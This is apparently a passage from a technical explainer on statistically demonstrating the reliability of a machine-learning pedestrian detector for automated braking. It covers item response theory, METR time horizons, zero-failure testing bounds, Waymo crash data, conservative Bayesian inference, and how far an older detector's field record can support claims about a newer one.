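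If A's pfd is 1 in 1,000 and B keeps its 122-point lead on the road, B's pfd is about 1 in 2,000. B would need a 400-point lead to reach 1 in 10,000. The absolute scale of these figures comes entirely from A's field record. The calculation is also invalid if the detectors share faults, as similar networks tend to. If A fails on every demand where B fails and on some others, B wins every comparison where only one detector fails, and those are the only comparisons that count. B's lead is then infinite, even though it may still fail half as often as A.

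### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, also estimates how difficult each question is. In the common two-parameter version, as Kang (2026) sets it out in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the system, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing here either. But the data are right and wrong answers, so the fitted model does give a success probability for each item in the test.

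Item response theory is useful when systems face different tests. Kang simulated ten self-driving systems in six environments, from a sunny suburb to a snowy intersection. The safest system faced only the three hardest environments, and an unsafe one faced only the three easiest. Ranking the systems by average score gave a Spearman's ρ of 0.916 with the true order, while item response theory recovered the order perfectly. It succeeded partly because Kang generated the data with the same formula that the method then fitted. The study evaluated the rankings and the correlation between estimated and true difficulties, neither of which shows whether the fitted failure rates would be right.

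To get a pfd, an assessor has to average the failure probabilities over real demands:

pfd = Σₓ OP(x) × [1 − P(success on x)]

Converting a rating into a failure rate requires knowing how difficult real demands are and how often each difficulty occurs. For example, if a = 1 for every demand, a detector with ability 10 fails on about 4.5 in 100,000 ordinary demands, which have difficulty 0. It also fails on half of the few demands with difficulty 10.

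| Share of hard demands | pfd | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 in 10,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 in 10,000 | Yes, just |

Both rows use the same detector and the same curve. In the upper row, one demand in a thousand accounts for about 92% of the failures. The failure rate therefore depends on how common the hard demands are, and no benchmark score contains that information.

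Estimating the difficulties is also hard, because it requires detectors that sometimes fail. If every detector handles a demand correctly, any sufficiently low difficulty fits the data. Kang's procedure keeps the estimate finite by assuming in advance that difficulties follow a bell curve, but that assumption then largely determines the estimate. This will usually be the case with reliable detectors, because they handle nearly all their demands correctly.

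### Task length

The AI evaluation organisation METR measures difficulty in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has skilled contractors time most of them, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a logistic curve. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the curve has the form

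P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models now have horizons of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

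The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

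Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

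A safety assessor would want to know the length of task at which an agent is 99.99% reliable. METR reports 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. In a set of 228 tasks, one broken task adds 0.44 percentage points to the measured failure rate, which is 44 times the failure rate that the braking requirement allows.

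The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to fill the gap in 2025. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human task time, just as a hardware part can have a constant failure rate λ. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, this model gives 99.99% reliability only on tasks of about 5 seconds. With a 40-hour horizon, the figure is about 21 seconds. A logistic curve that agrees with the half-life model at 50% and 80% gives different answers for higher reliabilities:

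| Reliability | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.99% | 5 seconds | 19 seconds |

If the 80% horizon were 2 hours instead of 3.2, the logistic curve would give less than a second.

METR's data also count against the assumption that every task carries the same constant risk. Its GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In six runs of each task between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were close to a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Most of the failures therefore look systematic, like those of a detector that always misses open umbrellas at dusk. The half-life model can still describe the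 average over many tasks, but it does not explain why particular tasks fail, and a different mix of tasks could have a different curve.

Task length is a poor measure of difficulty for the pedestrian detector, because a person recognises almost any pedestrian in a fraction of a second. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving. METR found similar exponential growth across domains but different horizons, so a horizon measured on software tasks does not apply to driving.

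### Two curves that agree in the middle

Suppose that the carmaker solves the problem of scale. It has an ability measure on which a detector at 0 fails on half of real demands and a detector at 1 fails on 10%, and it knows that B is at 3. It still has to choose a curve. The logistic curve of item response theory and the probit curve behind accuracy on the line are both standard choices, and both can pass exactly through the two known points:

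logistic: failure rate = 1 / (1 + 9^ability)

probit: failure rate = Φ(−1.2816 × ability)

| Ability | Logistic | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.006% |

At an ability of 3, B fails about 1.4 times in 1,000 demands on the logistic curve and about 6 times in 100,000 on the probit curve. The first rate is 14 times the required limit and the second is within it, so whether the car may use the detector depends on which curve is chosen.

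It is hard to choose between the curves using data from the middle of the range. At an ability of 0.5 they differ by 1.1 percentage points, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 6,400 demands at that ability, even if everything else were known exactly. Ndzomga recommends ranking agents on tasks with 30–70% success, but the two curves nearly coincide there, so a benchmark that ranks agents efficiently is poorly suited to choosing a curve.

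Data at an ability of 2 would help more, since about 1,000 demands would distinguish a failure rate of 1.2% from one of 0.5%. But many other curves are possible, and some can match the data at 0, 1 and 2 yet diverge at 3. Suppose the probit curve is right except for the umbrella fault, which affects 1 demand in 20,000 regardless of the detector's ability. The fault changes the failure rates at 0, 1 and 2 by at most 0.005 percentage points, but at 3 it raises the rate from 6 to 11 in 100,000, so B no longer meets the requirement.

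Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that doubt about an assumption carries over to any conclusion that depends on it. A confidence interval around a fitted curve usually leaves out doubt about the curve's shape, so the interval can be narrow even when the answer is wrong by a factor of 20. Extreme-value theory offers a more principled choice of curve for extrapolating from the worst observed cases, but it applies only under certain conditions. Otherwise, the carmaker can test the curve only by measuring detectors with failure rates already close to 1 in 10,000, which takes about as many demands as measuring B's failure rate directly.

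## How low a failure rate can testing alone demonstrate?

The direct way to measure a detector's failure rate is to run it on demands drawn from its operational profile and count the failures. This avoids choosing a curve, but it takes a lot of demands.

Suppose that B's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p and that demands are independent. B handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit on p with 95% confidence, a failure-free test must be long enough that a detector exactly at the limit would pass it at most 5% of the time:

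(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956 failure-free demands, or about 46,000 at 99% confidence. A clean run of 10,000 demands, the size of the benchmark, supports a limit of only about 3 in 10,000. Detector A's record, which supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, must contain at least 4,603 demands.

Good detectors often fail this test. If B's pfd is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 demands without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. For a 95% chance of passing, B would need a pfd of about 1 in 580,000.

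### When the detector fails during the test

A test with some failures can still support a limit if it is long enough. If B fails k times in n demands, the 95% bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i demands out of n. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure formula. B's 100 errors on 10,000 benchmark images give a bound of 1.18%, which is 118 times the limit. This bound applies only to images like those in the benchmark.

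Every failure makes the test longer:

| Failures | Demands needed to support 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |
| 100 | 1,180,000 |

The carmaker has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 30,000 demands, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 47,400. The extension gives a detector exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

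### Ultra-high reliability

Some systems require failure rates far lower than this kind of test can demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the software fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

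Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could shorten the testing by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values and extended it to the required level. Even if that trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

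Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also in 1993, when they considered what can be predicted from a long run without failures. If an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then sees n demands without a failure, the chance of another n without a failure is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about one half. So after 30,000 demands without a failure, B would have roughly an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without one.

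The braking requirement is much less extreme. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can establish very low failure rates if a system faces few demands and engineers can test it much faster than real time. But they add that somebody must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. For a pedestrian detector, the demands must also be realistic. If a pedestrian steps into a car's path once every 1,000 miles, collecting 30,000 demands on the road takes 30 million miles.

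### What robotaxi fleets can now show

The best-known calculation for cars is in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, which applies the zero-failure formula to miles instead of demands. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

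Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, have now driven about that first distance. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, and the company's data through June show 271.3 million. If the fleet kept adding about 50 million miles a quarter, it passed 275 million in July.

Whether that mileage is enough depends on how common the outcome is. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Some counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

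| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | Yes |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | Yes |
| Head-on, with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | No |

A lower death rate is still hard to demonstrate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just give 95% confidence that the rate is lower. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for taxis on city streets, because it includes motorways and rural roads. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, which makes a comparison feasible but doesn't establish the death rate.

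Results for a single city can look better than they are when a fleet has driven few miles there. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about two over the same distance. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, although it has to report the underlying crashes to the US road-safety regulator. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's taxis and 4.06 for human drivers. There is strong evidence that the taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do.

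It does not give the pfd of a pedestrian detector, though. Even if the detector caused all seven pedestrian-injury crashes, its pfd would depend on how many demands it faced. The estimate would be about 2.6 in 100,000 at one demand per 1,000 miles, but 2.6 in 1,000 at one per 100,000 miles. The miles also come from a series of software versions, while the zero-failure formula assumes that the system stays the same.

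### Starting from a partial belief

The formulas so far use no information about B from before the test. An assessor usually has some, for example from simulation or from the record of similar systems. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of the pfd, and updates it as test results come in. Unlike a classical 95% confidence level, a Bayesian 95% is the assessor's own probability that the pfd is below the limit.

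The weakness of this approach is that the assessor has to supply a complete prior. If the test has few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only the part that the assessor can defend, and takes the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for self-driving cars. Applied to B, the method has four steps:

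1. The assessor states a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that B's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000". Call the probability θ and the stricter goal ε.
2. Many priors fit this belief. The most pessimistic one puts all its weight on two points. It puts the favourable 90% exactly at ε, the worst value that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the required limit p, where an unacceptable detector is most likely to pass the test.
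3. B handles n demands without a failure. A detector with a pfd of ε does this with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and one just above the limit does it with probability of almost (1 − p)ⁿ.
4. Bayes' theorem gives the lowest confidence that the assessor can now have in the limit:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

After 8,302 failure-free demands, the two probabilities in step 3 are 0.920 and 0.436. The confidence is 0.9 × 0.920 / (0.9 × 0.920 + 0.1 × 0.436), or 95%. The classical test requires 29,956 demands, so using the belief reduces the testing by almost three-quarters.

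| Belief before testing | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% sure of 1 in 100,000 | 8,300 |
| 90% sure of 1 in 20,000 | 14,900 |
| 50% sure of 1 in 100,000 | 32,700 |
| 10% sure of 1 in 100,000 | 57,100 |
| 90% sure of 1 in 10,000 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the assessor starts out 90% sure of exactly what the carmaker has to show, and testing doesn't raise that confidence. The most pessimistic prior puts the good detector at the limit and the bad one just above it, so both are almost equally likely to pass any test. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the assessor's initial belief has to be about a stricter goal than the claim the test will support. The same belief does help with a weaker claim, since the assessor needs only 830 clean demands to become 95% sure of a failure rate no higher than 1 in 1,000.

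Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for RAND's problem. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

After a single failure, CBI can require more testing than the classical method. Suppose the assessor also accepts that no detector can have a pfd below 1 in 5 million. After one failure, the most pessimistic prior puts the good detector's pfd at that floor instead of at 1 in 100,000. A failure would be extremely unlikely at that pfd, so it is strong evidence that the detector is bad. The test then needs about 69,800 demands in total, compared with 47,400 for the classical test. In Zhao and colleagues' example with 43 deaths, CBI requires 79 billion miles and RAND's method requires 5 billion.

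The method therefore depends on a strong belief backed by good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest the evidence could come from simple backup systems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. The record of an older system is another possible source. B is a neural network with a benchmark score and no field record, so it is hard to see where 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would come from.

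### Failures that come in runs

All these counts assume that demands are independent, but on the road they often are not. Ten children who cross together at dusk are ten demands, but if the detector misses one of them, it will probably miss the others.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n demands without a failure becomes

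(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = p, failures are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A detector with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 then has a 74% chance of passing the 30,000-demand test, compared with 5% if failures were independent. To reject the detector 95% of the time, the carmaker would need ten times as many demands, about 300,000. If λ = 1, every demand has the same result as the first, so the detector passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

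An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao allow for uncertainty about it. They use a limit of 1 in 10,000, which was the target for a hardwired backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in the UK. The plant's software-based primary system had a looser target of 1 in 1,000. In one example, the assessor assigns a 5% probability each to positively and negatively correlated results. As demands without a failure accumulate, the most pessimistic confidence that the system meets the limit rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero.

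Confidence in the system's reliability falls because a very long clean run could mean either that the system is reliable or that the test keeps repeating conditions in which it happens to work. If the test is repeating such conditions, a clean run of any length is almost certain, so under the most pessimistic prior this explanation eventually becomes the more probable one. Doubts about negative correlation make no visible difference.

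That decline is a worst case, so an assessor who sees it should check whether the test is repetitive. A carmaker can reduce the problem by spreading test demands over many places, days and weather conditions, and by counting each group of similar demands as one.

### Mistakes in grading

Somebody, or some program, has to decide whether the detector handled each demand correctly. Let u be the share of correct responses that the graders mark as failures, and v the share of failures that they mark as correct. The measured failure rate is then

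p(1 − v) + (1 − p)u

Even if p is zero, the measured failure rate is u, so labelling errors limit how low a rate a test can demonstrate. For a perfect detector to have a 90% chance of no recorded failures over 30,000 demands, u must be at most about 1 in 284,000, and few people can label images that accurately.

The usual remedy is to recheck every apparent failure by hand. This takes little work because there are few of them, and it removes most false failures. But it doesn't catch failures that graders marked as correct. If graders overlook half of all failures, the carmaker needs 60,000 demands with no apparent failures instead of 30,000.

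The overlooked failures may also have something in common. If another neural network produces the labels and, like the network being tested, misses people with open umbrellas at dusk, no test that uses those labels will reveal the fault, however long it runs. Salako and Zhao mention faulty grading as one reason an unreliable system can pass a long series of tests.

On the road, the correct answer can be hard to establish even afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or it may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and their conclusion depends on the simulation. An undetected pedestrian who jumps back onto the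 kerb may not appear in the record.

### Using the same test twice

A test supports a limit on a detector's pfd only if the developers did not adjust the detector to that test. Suppose a detector with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 fails on 30 of 30,000 demands. The developers add those 30 cases to the training data, retrain the detector, and run the same test again. The new version may have no failures because it has learned those cases, even though its pfd on new demands has barely changed.

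Testing several detectors and choosing one that passes weakens the evidence, even without retraining. If a carmaker tests ten detectors, each exactly at the failure-rate limit and failing independently, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep that chance at 5%, the carmaker could require 99.5% confidence from each detector, which takes about 53,000 demands without a failure per detector. It could instead choose one detector using old data and collect 30,000 new demands for the final test.

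Recht and colleagues found little sign of such overfitting on ImageNet, but their test sets could detect only differences of about one percentage point, a hundred times the failure rate the braking requirement allows.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

Field records often list a failure without describing how the system failed. Salako and Muhammad showed in August 2026 that CBI can give too much confidence when this detail is missing, even though the method assumes the worst.

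Their example compares two assessors of a monitor that can raise false alarms or miss dangers. One assessor knows the type of each failure, and the other knows only the total. Both reach the same conclusion if there are no failures, but their conclusions can differ greatly after a single failure. In one case, the assessor who knows the type needs about 10 trillion further decisions without a failure to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the other assessor needs.

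The same formulas apply to B if its two kinds of failure are missing a pedestrian and finding one too late. As before, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the total pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. B then fails once, by missing a pedestrian.

| What the assessor knows | Total demands for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One failure, type unknown; each type has a probability of at least 1 in 10 million | 69,800 |
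| One miss; each type has a probability of at least 1 in 10 million | 85,000 |
| One miss; only the total has a minimum, 1 in 5 million | No number is enough |

The assumptions in the bottom row allow a good version of B to fail only by reacting late, never by missing anyone. The most pessimistic prior assumes this is the case. Under that prior, a single miss means B must be bad, and no later success can change this. Setting a minimum probability for each failure type excludes that possibility, but a good detector is still less likely to produce a miss than a failure of unknown type. An assessor who ignored the failure type and stopped at 69,800 demands would claim 95% confidence when the full evidence guarantees only 83%.

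CBI's guarantee holds for a particular description of the evidence. If the assessor leaves out a detail, the most pessimistic prior for the shorter description may not be the most pessimistic for the full facts. How much this matters depends on the numbers. Salako and Muhammad's thousandfold gap comes from figures they present as illustrations, for a monitor with a target of about one failure in 10 billion decisions. For B, the gap is about 20%, provided the assessor can defend a minimum for each type.

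If the record of each failure's type is lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two misses, two late detections, or one of each. This is safe because the confidence based on the total alone is a weighted average of these values, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. But the result can be very pessimistic, so a carmaker does better to record from the start whether each failure was a miss or a late detection.

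## What can be claimed for a new model believed to be no worse than one with a known record?

Testing detector B directly takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Detector A already has a field record, and B beats A on the benchmark, so the carmaker may hope that A's record can replace some of the testing.

The informal way to use the record is to scale A's failure bound by the ratio of benchmark errors. A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 1,000 and B makes half as many benchmark errors, so B's pfd should be at most 1 in 2,000. Even if this were sound, the bound would be five times higher than the requirement allows.

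Sampling error is a minor problem here. With 100 errors against 200, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.39 to 0.64. The larger problem is the assumption that the benchmark ratio also holds for dangerous failures on the road, where the ratio is a weighted average over types of demand:

pfd(B) / pfd(A) = Σᵢ wᵢ × rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of A's failures that occur on demands of type i, and rᵢ is B's failure rate on that type divided by A's. In the earlier example of day and night images, the ratio is 0.1 by day and 4.1 by night. If 10% of A's failures happen at night, the average is 0.5, as on the benchmark. If 30% do, the average is 1.3, and the limit for B becomes 1.3 in 1,000. B may also fail on types of demand that A always handles, and no multiple of A's failure rate accounts for those failures.

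### Using only the order

An assessor who doubts the ratio can use a weaker belief, that B is no worse than A. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what this belief supports when new software takes over the same job in the same environment, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They use c for the assessor's probability that pfd(B) ≤ pfd(A), which measures the assessor's confidence in improvement. From c they derive a limit on B's expected pfd. The expected pfd is the average of B's possible pfds, weighted by the assessor's beliefs, and it equals the assessor's probability that B will fail on its next demand.

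Suppose first that the assessor knows A's pfd to be exactly p_A. With probability c, B is no worse than A, so its pfd is at most p_A. With probability 1 − c, B is worse, and nothing limits how much worse, so its pfd could be 1. The worst-case expected pfd is therefore

c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p_A)

With p_A = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is 0.101. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt about B.

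Normally the assessor has only a bound on A's pfd, with some doubt α that the bound holds. In the worst case the two doubts never overlap, so the probability that B is no worse than A and A is within its bound can be as low as c − α. As long as c is greater than α, the worst-case expected pfd becomes

1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A)

If the assessor treats the 99% as a personal probability, Detector A's record gives p_A = 0.001 and α = 0.01. With c = 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.89 × 0.999, or about 0.111. So before B is tested, an assessor who is 90% sure that B is no worse than A must still allow for B failing on about one demand in nine.

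### What testing adds

A few successful demands remove most of this pessimism, because a detector that always fails cannot pass even one. After n demands without a failure, the most pessimistic prior puts 89% of the probability at p_A and the other 11% at some higher pfd, z. The expected pfd is then

[0.89 × p_A(1 − p_A)ⁿ + 0.11 × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.89 × (1 − p_A)ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ]

The worst z is low enough for B to have a fair chance of passing the test and high enough to raise the average. For n = 1,000, it is about 0.002.

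| Failure-free demands for B | Worst-case expected pfd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 111 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 5.1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 in 1,000 |

The figure never falls below 1 in 1,000, however long the test. The beliefs that B is no worse than A and that A's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 are both consistent with B's pfd being exactly 1 in 1,000. Test results can only move probability between values that the prior includes, and the most pessimistic prior includes none lower than that. Even complete confidence in improvement (c = 1) leaves the floor at 1 in 1,000. These beliefs let the carmaker claim fairly quickly that B's pfd is roughly within A's bound, but they guarantee no confidence that B meets the requirement of 1 in 10,000.

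### Getting below the old bound

Littlewood and colleagues show that the floor disappears if the assessor has enough confidence that A is free of faults, with a pfd of exactly zero. An assessor who is 50% sure of this, and 90% sure that B is no worse than A, must be at least 40% sure that both are fault-free. A fault-free system passes any test, so each success makes this possibility more likely. The worst-case expected pfd falls to 3.6 in 10,000 after 1,000 demands and to 0.37 in 10,000 after 10,000. Reaching 95% confidence that B meets the braking requirement would still take about 33,500 failure-free demands.

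Engineers sometimes hold such beliefs about simple protection systems, like those that shut down a nuclear reactor. It is hard to see how anyone could hold them about a neural network that gets 1 benchmark image in 50 wrong.

The assessor can also lower the floor by stating a probability distribution for A's pfd instead of a single bound. The floor is then the value that A's pfd has probability 1 − c of being below. Suppose A's record is 4,603 demands without a failure and the assessor initially considered every pfd equally likely. A's pfd then has a 10% chance of being below about 2.3 in 100,000, so with c = 0.9 the floor is well under the requirement.

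It is tempting at this point to use A's distribution as the prior for B. An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A might think this cautious. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic once B starts passing tests, and the effect on the detector is large:

| How the assessor treats B | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Uses A's distribution as B's prior | 25,400 |
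| Ignores A and considers every pfd equally likely | 30,000 |
| Certain that B is no worse than A, most pessimistic prior | 49,500 |
| 90% sure that B is no worse than A, most pessimistic prior | 72,000 |

The belief that B is no worse than A doesn't justify using A's distribution for B, which amounts to counting each of A's 4,603 demands as a demand on B. The belief still allows B to be exactly as good as A whenever A is good, and to only just miss the requirement whenever A is bad. A detector that only just misses the requirement is hard to identify by testing, so under the most pessimistic prior B needs about twice as many demands. The 30,000 in the table also depends on a convenient prior, which is why it can be lower than the figures that use A's record. A record of this length and the belief that B is no worse do not shorten B's test unless the assessor makes further assumptions.

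### Where the confidence could come from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified c, and they chose the values in their examples for illustration. A value of c for the two detectors could come from at least three sources.

One basis for believing that the new detector is no worse is a paired comparison, in which both detectors are tested on the same images. Suppose both fail on 60 images, the old detector alone on 140, and the new one alone on 40. A split that uneven leaves practically no doubt that the new detector is no worse on images of this kind. It remains uncertain whether the same is true on the road, and a larger benchmark of the same kind would not reduce that uncertainty.

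Running B on recordings of A's real demands would address that doubt directly. But if A handled all 4,603 demands correctly, B can at best match A. The recordings are more useful as a test of B itself. If nobody had used them to develop B, a run without failures would support an upper limit of 6.5 in 10,000 on B's probability of failure per demand, with 95% confidence.

Past rankings are another source for c. In Ndzomga's study, 90% of pairs kept their order, which would suggest c = 0.9, but only within one benchmark. Gevers and Daelemans found a near-random order across tasks, which would put c closer to 0.5. A suitable figure for B would have to come from counts of dangerous failures on the road for many pairs of detectors, which the ranking studies did not measure.

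The most convincing source is a design in which the new system can fail only where the old one fails. The carmaker could install both detectors and brake when either one sees a pedestrian. The combined system misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do, so

pfd(combined) = pfd(A) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

If A's pfd is 1 in 1,000, B has to catch 90% of the pedestrians that A misses to bring the probability that both miss down to 1 in 10,000. In the paired comparison above, B was right on 140 of A's 200 errors, or 70%, which would make that probability 3 in 10,000 if the same rate held on the road. To show a 90% catch rate with 95% confidence, B would have to catch 29 out of 29 pedestrians that A had missed. At one miss per 1,000 demands, collecting 29 misses takes about 29,000 demands, nearly as many as testing from scratch. The carmaker saves that effort only if A's fleet has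 already recorded its misses.

The combined system will also brake whenever either detector raises a false alarm. Its advantage is not quite certain, because the second network could, for example, delay the first one's output until it is too late to brake.

### Six kinds of improvement evidence

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes six situations in which an assessor might believe that a change was an improvement. In the two that involve stress tests, the "old" situation is the test and the "new" one is real use.

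| Evidence | Reason to expect improvement | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Better development methods | The makers built the new system to the same specification with less error-prone methods | It may be an unusually poor product of a good process |
| Fixed defects | The new system is the old one without some known faults | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults |
| Added protection | An extra monitor can trigger the safety action, so the new system fails only where the old one would | Additions occasionally make a system less safe |
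| Stress test of hardware limits | The test contains more of the demands that strain the hardware | Testers may have misjudged which demands are hard |
| Stress test of likely software faults | The test contains more of the demands on which earlier systems tended to fail | The tendency may not hold for this system |
| Reuse in an easier environment | A component with a good record moves to a place with fewer difficult inputs | The new place may be harder in ways nobody noticed |

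In each case, the assessor can estimate the doubt from how often similar changes have made things worse in the past.

Retraining a network is only weakly comparable to fixing a bug. A bug fix usually changes a few lines of code, whereas retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the new version may fail on demands that the old one handled. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier software versions are probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain how the models work. This objection is much weaker for added protection, where the argument depends on how the system combines the two networks' outputs, not on how either network works internally.

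### When the old record helps

Salako and colleagues also calculated how such evidence affects the amount of testing needed, and found that it can reduce the amount, leave it unchanged, or increase it.

Their method works on the detector if the assessor has an additional belief, namely 90% confidence in each detector separately that its pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. Suppose the assessor is also 95% sure that B is no worse than A, and sets no lower limit on A's pfd. The number of demands that B needs for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 then depends on A's record as follows:

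| Failure-free demands in A's record | Failure-free demands needed from B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,300 |
| 1 | 8,900 |
| 4,600 | 7,200 |
| 22,000 | 4,800 |
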